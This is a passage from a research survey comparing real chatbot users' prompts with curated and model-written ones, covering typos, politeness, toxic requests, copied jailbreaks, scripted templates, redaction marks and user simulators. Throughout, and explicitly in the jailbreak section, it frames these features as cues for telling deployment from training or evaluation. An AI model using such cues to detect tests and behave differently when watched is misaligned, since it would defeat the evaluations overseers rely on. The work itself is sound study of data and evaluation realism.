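| Asks for practical advice or steps | 29% | BrowseComp, 1% | 29 to 1 for a real user | 1.4 to 1 for the test |
| Concerns a niche subject | 7% | SimpleQA, 51% | 7 to 1 for the test | 1.9 to 1 for a real user |
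| Asks for an exact fact | 41% | SimpleQA, 97% | 2.4 to 1 for the test | 20 to 1 for a real user |

The largest ratios are the least certain, because each share comes from 100 prompts. One prompt in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 5%, which would cut the ratio of 75 to about 14. Labelling errors add to the uncertainty. If the model that checked the prompts wrongly labelled two of every 100 real users' prompts as puzzles, the true share of puzzles would be closer to 1% than 3%, and the ratio of 27 would be about 80.

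Each ratio also assumes that a prompt comes either from a real user or from one particular test. Suppose instead that one test prompt in 100 comes from BrowseComp and none of the others are deductive puzzles. Puzzles then make up 0.8% of test prompts, compared with 3% of real ones, so a puzzle becomes weak evidence for a real user. Creative requests raise the same problem. The checking model classified none of the SimpleQA prompts and 13% of real search prompts as creative, but MT-bench includes writing and role-play.

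The best candidates for telling training data from deployment are tasks that people have a reason to write in only one of the two. Requests to pick one label from a fixed list are common in older datasets and seem rare in chat, although a company that sorts its customer emails with a model would send many of them. Requests for advice on a family quarrel or feedback on the user's own CV suggest deployment, at least when the training data contains no prompts from real users. However, advice makes up only about 3% of ShareGPT, so even if the training set contained none, the model would lack this cue in about 97% of conversations.

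## Typos, grammar and casual wording

Chatbot users can make the same request in a complete, correctly spelled sentence or in a few lower-case words with a typo. Researchers call such departures from edited prose "noise", although some, such as slang, are deliberate. Language models rarely misspell words unless asked to, so noise looks like an obvious sign of a human writer.

### Kinds of noise

Some errors are typing slips. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds. Someone typing "recipe" might hit a neighbouring key instead of the right one and get "recioe" (replacement), hit both keys and get "recipoe" (insertion), miss a key and get "recpe" (deletion), or type two letters in the wrong order and get "reicpe" (transposition). Transposition often happens when one hand gets ahead of the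 other.

Other errors come from not knowing the correct form. Someone who believes "definately" is right will write it every time, whereas accidental typos vary. People writing in a second language also choose the wrong verb form or an unusual word. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) imitated learners of English and "lazy" users, who write "pls" and drop words. They gave both groups spelling errors, so a typo alone doesn't distinguish a learner from a native speaker in a hurry.

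Users do the rest by choice. They leave out capitals and full stops, write in fragments, use slang, and give commands without "please". These invented prompts show some common combinations.

| As typed | Cleaned version | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| whats teh differnce between a virus and bacteria | What is the difference between a virus and a bacterium? | two slips, no capital, apostrophe or question mark |
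| Please to explain me why my plant have yellow leafs. | Please explain why my plant has yellow leaves. | second-language grammar |
| email to landlord, heating broken 3 days, make it firm | Please write a firm email telling my landlord that the heating has been broken for three days. | fragments, no capital, no courtesy |

### Counting errors

The usual tool is a spelling checker, which flags every word that isn't in its dictionary, so the raw count can be misleading. *PromptSet* (Pister, Paul and colleagues, 2024) collected 61,448 distinct prompts that programmers had written into open-source Python code, and a spelling checker flagged close to 28,000 errors in the English ones. Many of these were names or programming terms. Dropping capitalised words and words with underscores left 16,989. Two of the researchers then checked 200 of the remaining errors by hand and judged only 33% to 40%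 to be real. This suggests a total of 5,600 to 6,800 typos, which is about one for every eight prompts and only a fifth to a quarter of the raw count.

The corrected figure is still rough. The paper concludes that about one prompt in eight contains a typo, but the true share may be lower because some prompts may contain several. It may also be higher, because the filter removed any real typos in capitalised words and a spelling checker misses errors that form another word, such as "form" for "from".

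Chat logs contain the same names and code, and more foreign words. An English spelling checker would flag almost every word of a message in another language. A filter that keeps only English messages would still let through some that mix languages. A grammar checker could also flag the gaps left where personal details were removed from WildChat.

Grammar checkers do badly on casual text in general. For *ErAConD* (Yuan, Pham and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers who spoke English as a second language chatted with a bot about films or the pandemic, and two graduate students corrected their 1,735 messages by hand. An existing grammar-correction model, tested on some of the messages, made an average of 72 of the students' corrections and 445 others. Some of the 445 were probably legitimate fixes to capitals and punctuation, because the test appears to have counted only serious errors. After further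 training on the chat messages, the model made only 13 extra corrections, but it also made only 27 of the students' corrections. Counting serious errors with the first version would give more than twice the actual number, and counting them with the second would give less than a fifth of it.

People don't agree on the number of errors either. In the conversations that both students corrected, one made 168 corrections and the other 116, and only 59 were the same. Yet each accepted about 96% of the other's corrected sentences, so they disagreed mostly about which changes were necessary.

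Prompt length also distorts comparisons of how many prompts contain errors. The crowdworkers made about one spelling error per 200 words. At that rate, a prompt of roughly 15 words, Alpaca's average, has a 7% chance of containing an error, while one of roughly 220 words, WildChat's average, has a 65% chance. The share of prompts with errors would therefore be about nine times as high in WildChat even if its users made errors at the same rate as Alpaca's model. Counting errors per word corrects for this, but the difference still affects a model that processes one message at a time, because a longer message is more likely to contain a typo.

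### Noise in real conversations

No published study appears to have used the same method to count typos in both a chat log (WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M) and an instruction dataset (Alpaca, Dolly or a newer one), so the available evidence is indirect.

The students made an average of 1.35 corrections to each of the crowdworkers' messages, and 55% of the corrections concerned punctuation or capitals. Another 15% were mostly for missing apostrophes and abbreviations. There was only about one spelling error for every 15 messages. Missing capitals and punctuation may therefore be a more useful cue than typos, because they are more common. The crowdworkers were learners in a paid study, though, and their messages averaged just 14 words.

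*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes messages that people sent to ChatGPT when they were unhappy with an answer. One reads "thats wrong its A. So imma ask u again after this", and another includes "THis IS NOT rght". The paper uses these messages to illustrate frustration, so they can't show how common such errors are. They suggest that typos and casual wording may be easier to find in quick follow-ups than in opening requests, which users may write with more care or paste from elsewhere.

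People also write a little differently to a chatbot than to a person. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) used a language model to rate messages from Amazon customers on five-point scales. Messages to human agents scored 5.3% higher on grammar and 14.5% higher on politeness than messages to chatbots, while the two were about equally informative. The paper gives only relative differences, but another of its results limits how large the gaps can be. When a model rewrote messages to human agents in a more polished style, their grammar scores rose by 56.9%. Since no score can exceed 5, the originals must have averaged 3.2 or less, so the grammar gap is at most 0.16 of a point. By the same reasoning, the politeness gap is at most 0.38 of a point. Gaps this small would seldom be visible in a single message, though they may show up across thousands.

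WildChat may understate how often ordinary users make typos. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared it with the conversations of about 12,000 Bing Copilot users. The most active Copilot users wrote longer sentences than the rest, and WildChat's mix of tasks and subjects was closest to theirs. The study didn't measure typos, so this inference assumes that more active users make fewer of them.

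### Politeness

Researchers usually measure politeness by counting words such as "please", "thanks" and "sorry". In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) counted such words in English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, after removing prompts that scripts had probably sent. "Please" became more frequent from the user's first message to the second, then less frequent, and thanks typically came in the last message. The researchers suggest that a fluent reply leads users to treat the chatbot more like a person. Part of the rise may come from the measure, which divides the number of polite words by message length. Second messages tend to be shorter, and one "please" makes up 1% of a 100-word message but 10% of a 10-word one.

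*Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) compared 15,881 English WildChat conversations with 10,784 conversations between two people, using software to count 32 kinds of politeness marker. WildChat users softened their messages with hedges, apologies and "please" slightly more often than ChatGPT did (about 0.4 more markers per 100 words), while ChatGPT used more emotional language.

The study doesn't show whether people are ruder to chatbots than to each other. The human pairs were given articles to discuss, and neither person was there to help the other, so Mitiaeva and Xiao compared only the two speakers within each dataset, not the datasets with each other. They also kept only conversations with at least seven messages, which may have selected for patient users. And word counts can't separate the user's own courtesy from a "please" in a pasted email.

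A much larger count suggests that few users are polite. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from April and May 2026. A model labelled the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of them, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%. "Blunt" presumably includes any plain request without courtesy. The researchers did little testing of the labels. They tried each set of categories on ten WildChat conversations and revised the instructions until the model's labels matched their own on all ten. Even on ten conversations that hadn't been used to revise the instructions, a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of 74%.

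Bluntness is a weak cue for telling real users' prompts from curated ones, because people who write training instructions also have little reason to say "please". A polite prompt could come from one of the few polite users or from a model playing a user, since simulated users in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) were always polite.

### How curated data loses its noise

People who wrote curated prompts knew others would read them. Open Assistant, for example, awarded points for popular contributions, which gave volunteers a reason to check their spelling. Some errors will have remained, as they did in the paid crowdworkers' messages.

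Model-written prompts contain few errors to begin with, and filters remove many of the garbled ones. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) used a model to grade the prompts in SmolTalk, a largely synthetic instruction dataset, from "very poor" to "excellent". The model rated more than 95% of the prompts in single-turn conversations "good" or "excellent". These grades measure overall quality rather than spelling, so a clear request with one typo could still be rated "good".

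Rewriting by a model is more thorough. Zhang and Yu asked a model for two new versions of each customer message, one a point higher on the scales for grammar, politeness and vocabulary and the other a point lower. Grammar scores rose by 56.9% in the polished version but fell by only 15.8% in the sloppy one. Part of the difference may come from messages that already had the lowest score. But the model may also be better at tidying text than at making it worse, in which case a request for light editing could remove most of a message's noise.

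Developers also have a reason to put noise back into training data. Zhang and Yu trained a model to identify what customers wanted and tested it on messages to chatbots. Compared with training on the original messages alone, adding both rewritten versions raised accuracy by 2.9%, while training on only the sloppy versions lowered it by 2.6%. This method produces synthetic data with errors in it, as does adding artificial typos to tests.

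### How much a typo reveals

Suppose one in eight real prompts contains a typo, as in PromptSet, and one in 200 synthetic prompts does, which is a guess. A typo is then 25 times as likely in a real prompt as in a synthetic one, so finding one raises the probability that a prompt is real from 50% to 96%. Finding no typo lowers it only to 47%. Most real prompts would contain no typo, because users typed carefully, used autocorrect or pasted edited text.

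The ratio of 25 applies only when real prompts are compared with clean synthetic text. If volunteers who write prompts for a curated dataset make half as many typos as real users, the ratio is 2. Mixing real prompts into the training data also lowers the ratio. If 14% of the prompts came from WildChat and the rest were clean synthetic ones, about 2.2% would have a typo, and the ratio would fall to about 6.

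Spaces or line breaks at the beginning or end of a prompt are invisible to a human reader but are still part of a model's input. Pister and colleagues found them in 33.5% of the prompts in their code collection and in 16.8% of a separate set of prompts that developers had sent to ChatGPT. They could therefore be more common in chat than typos. But a single command removes them, so their presence may depend more on the software that handled a prompt than on who wrote it.

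## Jailbreak templates, toxic requests and automated traffic in the logs

The public chat logs commonly contain material that is rare in curated datasets, including sexual or abusive requests, prompts copied from the internet to get round a chatbot's rules, and messages that programs send in bulk. Several research teams have counted this material, usually to remove it. Much of it depends on how the two websites that collected the logs worked, so it may not be typical of other chatbots.

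### Toxic requests

Researchers use "toxic" for sexual, hateful, violent or harassing text. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that scores messages for such content, on six datasets. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the likelihood ratio, which is the share of user messages flagged in WildChat divided by the share flagged in each other dataset.

| Dataset | User turns flagged | Chatbot turns flagged | WildChat's user rate ÷ this one |
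|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.01% | 0.02% | about 600 |
| Dolly | 0.00% | 0.04% | no upper limit |
| Open Assistant | 0.53% | 0.45% | 11 |
| ShareGPT | 0.16% | 0.28% | 38 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% | 2 |
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% | 1 |

Allowing for rounding, these figures mean the tool flagged none of Dolly's 15,011 prompts and between three and seven of Alpaca's 52,002. But ShareGPT, which real users wrote, has a lower rate than Open Assistant, which volunteers wrote. ShareGPT's users chose which conversations to share and may have left out explicit ones. A high rate of toxic requests therefore suggests that nobody selected the conversations, but it doesn't show that the users were real.

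The figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M is less certain than the others because it comes from a random sample of 1,000 examples. If each example was a whole conversation of about two turns, the tool flagged roughly 60 user messages, and the true rate could easily be from 2% to 4%.

The moderation tool also misses many toxic messages. Zhao and colleagues ran a second classifier, Detoxify, on WildChat. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns, and the moderation tool flagged 6.05%. At least one of them flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the tools disagree mainly because each misses toxic messages that the other catches.

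The total share of toxic messages can be estimated from the overlap between the two tools' flags, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. The moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns, and it caught 46% of the messages that Detoxify flagged. If it also caught 46% of all toxic messages, the total would be 6.05% divided by 0.46, or about 13% of user turns. The true share could be higher, because both tools are likely to miss subtle messages, or lower, because some flags were wrong.

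Zheng and colleagues also found many harmful messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M that the moderation tool hadn't flagged. They built a deliberately hard test from such messages, on which a newer version of the tool scored 0.36 out of 1 and GPT-4 scored 0.71. Missed messages don't change the ratios in the table if the tool misses the same proportion in every dataset. But if the toxic prompts in curated data are subtler than those in the logs, the ratios are too high.

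### What the flagged messages contain

Sexual content accounts for 88.51% of the user turns that the moderation tool flagged in WildChat. Those turns make up 5.4% of all user turns, and turns flagged for anything else make up 0.7%. In Open Assistant, the rate for all categories together is 0.53%. Sexual requests therefore account for almost all of the gap between the two datasets, and other flagged content, such as threats and insults, may be only slightly more common in WildChat than in Open Assistant.

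LMSYS-Chat-1M has a different mix of unsafe content. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe if the moderation tool flagged any message in it, whether from the user or the model. By this measure, 54,427 conversations (5%) were unsafe. Of these, 62% had sexual content, 39% harassment, 17% violence, 7% hate and 2% self-harm, with some conversations in more than one category.

The rate also varies by model. The tool flagged a user message in 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 3.2% with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, 5.0% with GPT-4 and 22.8% with the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna. All four were on the same website in the same months. One likely reason for the difference is that users who wanted sexual stories stayed with a model that would write them. The tool flagged the larger Vicuna's replies in 6,721 of its 31,111 conversations, compared with 53 of 29,971 for a Llama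 2 model whose developers had trained it to refuse. A few very active users could also have produced the difference.

Models sometimes produce toxic text unprompted, but this seems to be less common than users eliciting it. Schneider and colleagues read 500 randomly chosen LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations with high toxicity scores and concluded that users had mostly asked for the toxic content or provoked it.

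WildChat looks more toxic when counted by conversation than by message, because one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation. The standard releases leave out every conversation that either tool flagged. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of these releases. The first has 837,989 conversations, so the filter removed 19% of the original 1,039,785. The filter removed about a third of the later, larger collection, taking out 1.54 million conversations and leaving 3.2 million.

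The standard release of WildChat contains very few toxic prompts. If a model's other training data also has few, a toxic message could be strong evidence of deployment, even if WildChat makes up 14% of the training mixture. The earlier limit of 7 on the likelihood ratio wouldn't apply, because the filtered prompts no longer match real traffic. However, developers also need toxic requests to teach a model to refuse them, so the training data for a model taught this way includes many toxic prompts, whatever the six datasets in the table contain.

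### Copied jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a chatbot produce something its developer has trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks in WildChat are exact copies of texts that circulate online. Zhao and colleagues counted the seven most prominent. The most common appears 3,903 times from 211 users, or about 18 times per user, with users estimated from IP addresses. Another appears 2,337 times from 531 users, or about four times per user. The other five appear between 274 and 1,684 times each.

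The seven prompts appear 9,845 times, making up about 0.4% of user messages. They came from at most 1,297 of the log's 204,736 addresses (0.6%), and from fewer if some people sent more than one of the prompts. People who sent one often came back and pasted it again.

A copied jailbreak suggests a real user rather than a Dolly contributor, since nobody writing a cooperative example would include one. It is much weaker evidence against a safety test, because testers can copy the same public texts, and some tests are built from the logs themselves. Zheng and colleagues, for example, made a safety benchmark of 50 logged conversations by taking five jailbreak attempts against each of ten models. If the seven prompts made up 5% of a safety test, each would be about 13 times as common there as in WildChat. A model that recognised one, and had started at even odds between a test and a real user,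 should then conclude that it is probably being tested.

### Scripts and templates

The logs also contain many prompts that are identical except for a filled-in part. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) looked for opening text of at least 500 characters shared by 100 or more conversations. In the later WildChat release, these templates account for 39% of conversations, and the ten most common account for more than 15%.

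The most common template, found in 200,698 conversations, is an instruction to play a character in a group chat for players of the game Blockman Go. Someone apparently connected the free chatbot to another product, so these prompts may contain the players' words. The second most common, found in 145,547 conversations, is a request for descriptions to feed to Midjourney, an image generator. Other templates are requests to write about a film in Russian, decide whether a text is a job advertisement, or label the names and concepts in financial documents.

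Two of the ten are requests for training data. One, with 44,020 conversations, is for synthetic examples of different styles of thinking, and the other, with 21,045, is for questions and worked answers about a passage in Vietnamese. Together they make up 2% of the release. Some WildChat users were therefore generating the kind of synthetic data that researchers compare WildChat with.

Template traffic can come from people as well as programs. Schneider and colleagues found a prompt asking the model to write a single dot and wait almost 1,000 times in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They considered it unlikely that a person had entered it so often. But the jailbreak counts show that hundreds of people can paste the same text, so the repeated prompts could have come from one script or from many people following the same online advice. Counting the addresses that sent each prompt would help distinguish between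 these sources.

### How researchers filter the logs

Researchers have removed repeated prompts for different purposes, and each team wrote its own rule for doing so. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, wanted to train a model that imitates users, as did Suh and colleagues. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, needed varied questions for a test of factual accuracy.

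| Team | Starting data | What the team removed | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | English LMSYS-Chat-1M | opening messages repeated more than three times, or with the same first or last 25 characters | 777,000 | 295,000 | 62% |
| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues | distinct English LMSYS prompts of 32 characters or more | redacted, duplicate and nearly identical prompts | 516,771 | 294,333 | 43% |
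| Naous and colleagues | English WildChat | templates found by counting seven-word sequences and reading the commonest | 478,498 | 384,336 | 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | English WildChat | opening messages with any seven-word sequence that occurs over 100 times | 474,405 | 301,396 | 36% |
| Suh and colleagues | English part of the later release, without the overlap | the same | 1,016,665 | 247,830 | 76% |
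| Hicke and Tomlinson | later release, all languages | addresses with over 161 conversations, or over three countries, states or languages | 3.2 million | 2.5 million | 21% |

Suh and colleagues removed nearly twice as many conversations as Naous and colleagues, though both started with almost the same set. The difference comes from how their rules treat common phrases. Naous and colleagues read the frequent patterns and removed those they judged to be templates. One template appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations, or 17% of the English log and up to 86% of what they removed. It may be an earlier part of the Midjourney family, the only one of Hicke and Tomlinson's ten families that didn't occur mainly in late bursts.

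Suh and colleagues' rule automatically removes any opening message containing a seven-word sequence that occurs more than 100 times. Many people open a request with the seven words "I want you to act as a". If that phrase exceeds the threshold, the rule removes every opening message that contains it, including those somebody wrote from scratch.

Schneider and colleagues' rule is even stricter. "Write a short story about" is exactly 25 characters long, so if the rule works as they describe it, two strangers who begin with those words count as automated traffic even when they ask for stories about different things. This probably explains part of the 62%, and it leaves too few ordinary requests with common openings in the remaining conversations.

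Rules can also miss templates. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues removed prompts whose Jaccard similarity, the number of items two texts share divided by the number that appear in either, was above 0.9. If the items are words and no word repeats, two 20-word prompts that differ in one word have a similarity of 19/21, or 0.905, and the filter catches them. Two ten-word prompts that differ in one word have a similarity of 9/11, or 0.82, and both stay. A series of requests to introduce different companies could easily survive this rule. Hicke and Tomlinson's 500-character rule misses short templates and long ones where the filled-in part comes early.

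Hicke and Tomlinson's main filter removes conversations based on their sender rather than their text. It removed 3,099 hashed IP addresses (scrambled to hide the originals) with 677,000 conversations, an average of 218 each. The limits were meant to catch shared networks, so the filter probably removed some ordinary users. It also can't catch a script that keeps changing its address. The later release has about 1.7 conversations per address, compared with five in the first, and the numbers of addresses and conversations jumped at the same times. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore also excluded everything from September 2024 onwards.

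*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used a gentler rule, grouping WildChat prompts by their first 100 characters, ignoring differences in spacing, and keeping at most five from each group. The filtered log therefore still shows that people send each template, but not how often. The text alone also doesn't show whether 1,000 copies of a prompt came from one person or from 1,000. Counting each prompt once per user would give a better estimate of what users ask for. The second jailbreak above would then count 531 times instead of 2,337, and a prompt repeated by a script at a single address would count once.

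### How one template changes an average

Suppose 80 people each send a 100-token message, and four of them write "please". The average length is 100 tokens, and 5% of the messages are polite. A script then sends 20 copies of a 700-token template that contains the word "please".

| | 80 people | With the script |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 100 tokens | 220 tokens |
| Median length | 100 tokens | 100 tokens |
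| Messages with "please" | 5% | 24% |

The script sent a fifth of the messages, about the same share that Naous and colleagues removed from English WildChat. It more than doubled the mean message length without changing the median. A template that makes up a share *p* of the messages shifts the mean by *p* times the difference between the template's length and the average length of the other messages. Here the shift is 0.2 × 600, or 120 tokens. A ten-token template would have lowered the mean to 82 tokens.

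The change in politeness matters more for telling sources apart. If 5% of the prompts in a curated dataset contain "please", the word doesn't help distinguish them from the 80 people's prompts. With the script included, the likelihood ratio is 4.8 in favour of the log. A researcher would conclude that real users are unusually polite, although one person's template causes the whole effect. The same can happen with any feature of a frequently repeated template, such as a spelling mistake or a missing full stop.

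### Redaction marks and other signs of a public log

Removing personal details from a log can leave placeholders in the text, such as "NAME_1" for a name. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues dropped 30.9% of their English LMSYS prompts, about 160,000, because they had been anonymized. Zheng and colleagues' own method removed whole conversations, so the placeholders presumably come from a further step before release. WildChat's anonymization software covered ten languages, so personal details in the log's other languages may have remained.

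The model that answered the original message saw the real name. In live traffic, a placeholder appears only if something removes the name first, as some companies' software may do to protect customers. A placeholder is therefore evidence against deployment, even though a real user wrote the rest of the message. If placeholders appear in 30.9% of LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts and, at a guess, 0.1% of live ones, finding one favours the log by about 300 to 1, while finding none favours live traffic by only 1.4 to 1. Nearly a third of the cases in a test built from logged prompts would be recognisable as a test unless its designers replaced the placeholders or left those prompts out, as Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did.

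Sexual requests may also be more common in the public logs than on mainstream products. Hicke and Tomlinson used a model to sort Bing Copilot conversations by subject. It classed 0.6% of the least active users' conversations as adult, and about 0.2% of the most active users'. In WildChat, OpenAI's tool flagged 5.4% of user turns as sexual. These figures use different units and definitions, but a ninefold gap is too large to dismiss. A free service that requires no account would probably attract more of these requests. The ratio depends on the product, since such requests would be ordinary on an app for romantic role-play.

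Repetition is the easiest of these signs for a researcher to find but the least useful to a model, which usually sees one conversation at a time and so can't compare a template with its thousands of copies. A model could recognise the Midjourney template only if it had learned the wording in training, for example from an unfiltered copy of WildChat. Even then, recognising it would tell the model little, because companies also send deployed models the same instructions thousands of times with different text filled in.

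## How model-written users differ from real ones

Templates and redaction marks can appear in a single message, but a conversation also shows how the user reacts to the chatbot. Developers often generate whole conversations by having a model, called a user simulator, write the user's side, as in UltraChat. User simulators tend to produce idealized users who are clear, cooperative, talkative and easily pleased. A chatbot trained on many such conversations could detect when a real user behaves differently.

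### Why a helpful assistant writes a poor user

A user simulator is usually an ordinary chatbot model prompted to play a person with a goal, such as planning a trip. But developers have trained that model to give complete, well-organised answers and to go along with the other party's wishes. Real users, by contrast, leave things out because typing takes effort, and they may work out what they want only after seeing a first attempt. They ignore suggestions that don't interest them, and they usually leave without comment once they have what they came for.

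A model prompted to play the user keeps its habits as an assistant. It tends to state the whole request at once, stick to its script, go along with diversions and keep chatting after the task is done. Ding and colleagues addressed one such habit in 2023 by deleting the simulated user's thanks from UltraChat, along with the "You're welcome" that followed. This made the user less effusive but didn't change how it made requests.

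Naous and colleagues tested two of these habits. In the first test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, such as one about the nickname of the monster that Beauty loved. The chatbot replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. The simulator then writes the user's next message. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave an answer in 61% of 2,000 such conversations, although the user it was simulating had just asked the question.

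In the second test, the chatbot can't tell the user who sang "I'm a Nut" and offers to talk about unusual musical instruments instead. GPT-4o accepted such diversions 29% of the time. The researchers didn't give either test to people, some of whom might also have guessed an answer or changed the subject.

### Training a model on the user's side

Naous and colleagues then trained a simulator, UserLM, to predict the user's messages instead of the chatbot's replies. They trained it on 343,951 English WildChat conversations, after removing templates and setting aside about a tenth of the rest for validation and testing. They divided the data by user, so UserLM never trained on conversations from the people in its test set.

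A conversation with three user messages provides four training examples, one for each message and a fourth in which the correct output is a special marker that ends the conversation. UserLM also needs a goal so that researchers can steer it towards a particular task. GPT-4o therefore summarised what the user wanted in each conversation, for example "recommendations of places to see in Algeria". The summaries left out the details so that UserLM couldn't simply copy them.

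The researchers first measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. They tested the models on PRISM, a separate dataset of 8,011 conversations with recruited participants. The larger UserLM, with 8 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 7.4 on the participants' messages, compared with 36.3 for a Llama 3 assistant of the same size.

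They also compared UserLM with GPT-4o playing a user. They told GPT-4o in its prompt that people make typos, punctuate imperfectly, avoid effort and split information across turns, and warned it not to overdo these habits. The figures for people come from PRISM.

| Measure | GPT-4o | UserLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.42% | 94.55% | 94.01% |
| Word overlap with the summary of the goal | 7.68% | 2.69% | 1.68% |
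| F1 score for ending the conversation | 1.38 | 63.54 | – |
| Human-likeness score from an AI-text detector | 3.31 | 80.21 | 90.15 |
| Doesn't answer its own question | 38.85% | 93.95% | – |
| Rejects the diversion | 70.95% | 94.65% | – |

The variety score compares pairs of opening messages and seems to measure the share of their combined vocabulary found in only one of them. By that measure, two openings written by GPT-4o share about a quarter of their words, while two written by people share about 6%. As with templates, only someone who compares many conversations would notice this similarity.

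The F1 score combines the share of the simulator's endings that were correct and the share of real endings that it caught. GPT-4o's score of 1.38 out of 100 implies that it caught only about one real ending in 140. A chatbot receives no message when a user leaves, so the only cue it can notice is that a user is still writing after the task seems finished.

The detector, Pangram, estimates the probability that a person wrote a text. The researchers gave it only opening messages of 50 to 200 tokens because it is unreliable on shorter ones. This excluded many real messages, such as five-word follow-ups, so the gap between 3.31 and 90.15 measures only how recognisable GPT-4o's longer openings are.

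A simulator that starts from an assistant model keeps some of the assistant's style even after training on real users. When Naous and colleagues started from the assistant version of Llama 3, the detector score was 56.54, compared with 80.21 when they started from the version with only pretraining. The choice of conversation log seems to matter less. USP, a simulator another team trained on about 95,000 LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, scored 77.73.

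A more capable assistant isn't necessarily better at playing a user. GPT-4o did better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of the six measures but worse on the other three: ending conversations, staying in the user's role and rejecting diversions.

### Why the assistant's score fell

Naous and colleagues next had the simulators bring 65 small maths and programming tasks to a GPT-4o assistant, ten times each. The assistant solved 74.6% of the tasks when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did.

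When playing the user, UserLM repeated a necessary piece of information in 54% of conversations, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. It added demands of its own, such as a name for the function, in 44% of conversations, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. UserLM also varied its wording more. For example, it might ask the assistant to keep certain numbers in one conversation and to ignore all other numbers in another.

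The paper presents 57.4% as the more realistic estimate of how well the assistant would do with people, but several features of the experiment may have lowered it. The researchers discarded any UserLM message longer than 25 words, because longer messages tended to give away the whole problem. This limit partly caused UserLM's gradual release of information. The researchers also stopped UserLM from ending conversations, which real users do freely.

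Most of the drop came from maths, where the assistant's score fell from 85% to 46%. In programming it fell only from 70% to 63%. These averages imply that about 20 of the 65 tasks were maths problems, and that they account for about 70% of the overall drop. Every piece of information in the maths problems was necessary, so the assistant couldn't reliably solve one when the user left something out. UserLM revealed only 76.5% of the pieces on average, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o.

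Real users also leave things out, but they can notice a wrong answer and supply what is missing. The experiment shows that the assistant's score depends heavily on the simulator, but not which simulator gives the right score, because nobody ran the same tasks with real users.

### A thousand real conversations and their imitations

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated users on the same tasks. Its framework, realsim, starts from about 1,000 WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations in 16 domains, including job applications, health, travel and poetry. A model summarised each user's task in fewer than 20 words, and seven simulators then talked to a GPT-4o-mini chatbot about the same task.

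The researchers compared the conversations on eight dimensions: what the user asked for, feedback to the chatbot, emotion, personal details, knowledge of the subject, length, style and errors. Of the seven simulators, one was UserLM and the other six were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, each with a generic and a tailored persona. The generic persona was just "a human user", while the tailored one suited the task, such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes" for a conversation about managing diabetes. Words per message in the table below are calculated from the other two columns.

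| Who wrote the user's side | Words per conversation | User messages | Words per message | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150 | 7.01 | 21 | 9.17 |
| UserLM | 90 | 7.43 | 12 | 10.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 7.01 | 60 | 2.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tailored | 524 | 6.34 | 83 | 2.95 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 4.32 | 72 | 2.00 |
| Gemma 3, tailored | 412 | 5.23 | 79 | 1.98 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 5.03 | 131 | 9.91 |
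| GPT-5.2, tailored | 2,102 | 7.01 | 300 | 6.52 |

With the generic persona, GPT-5.2 nearly matched people's error rate, but its messages were six times as long as theirs. All six prompted simulators had instructions about typos, imperfect punctuation and lazy typing. GPT-5.2 evidently followed the advice about errors much more closely than GPT-4o-mini did, but neither model kept its messages as short as a lazy typist would. A newer model can therefore become more realistic in its errors while becoming less realistic in its message length, so a chatbot that relied on typos to recognise people would mistake GPT-5.2 for a person.

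GPT-5.2's errors are also distributed differently from people's. The researchers measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values in one set would have to change to match those in the other. GPT-5.2's average error rate differs from people's by only 0.74, but the distance is 4.02, so some of its conversations must have had too few errors and others too many. UserLM's average is further from people's, but its distance is only 1.87. If the error rate is a count per conversation, GPT-5.2 also made far fewer errors per word than people did, because it wrote four times as many words.

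Two style measures gave less obvious results. People's messages scored as harder to read than GPT-4o-mini's on a standard readability formula, with a school grade level of 11.4 compared with 6.8. The formula counts words per sentence, so leaving out full stops can make simple writing look difficult. People also repeated words sooner than the prompted simulators did. This is consistent with Naous and colleagues' finding that people's openings are more varied, because that test compared messages from different people, and a person can use a small vocabulary that differs from everyone else's.

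### Praise, emotion and personal details

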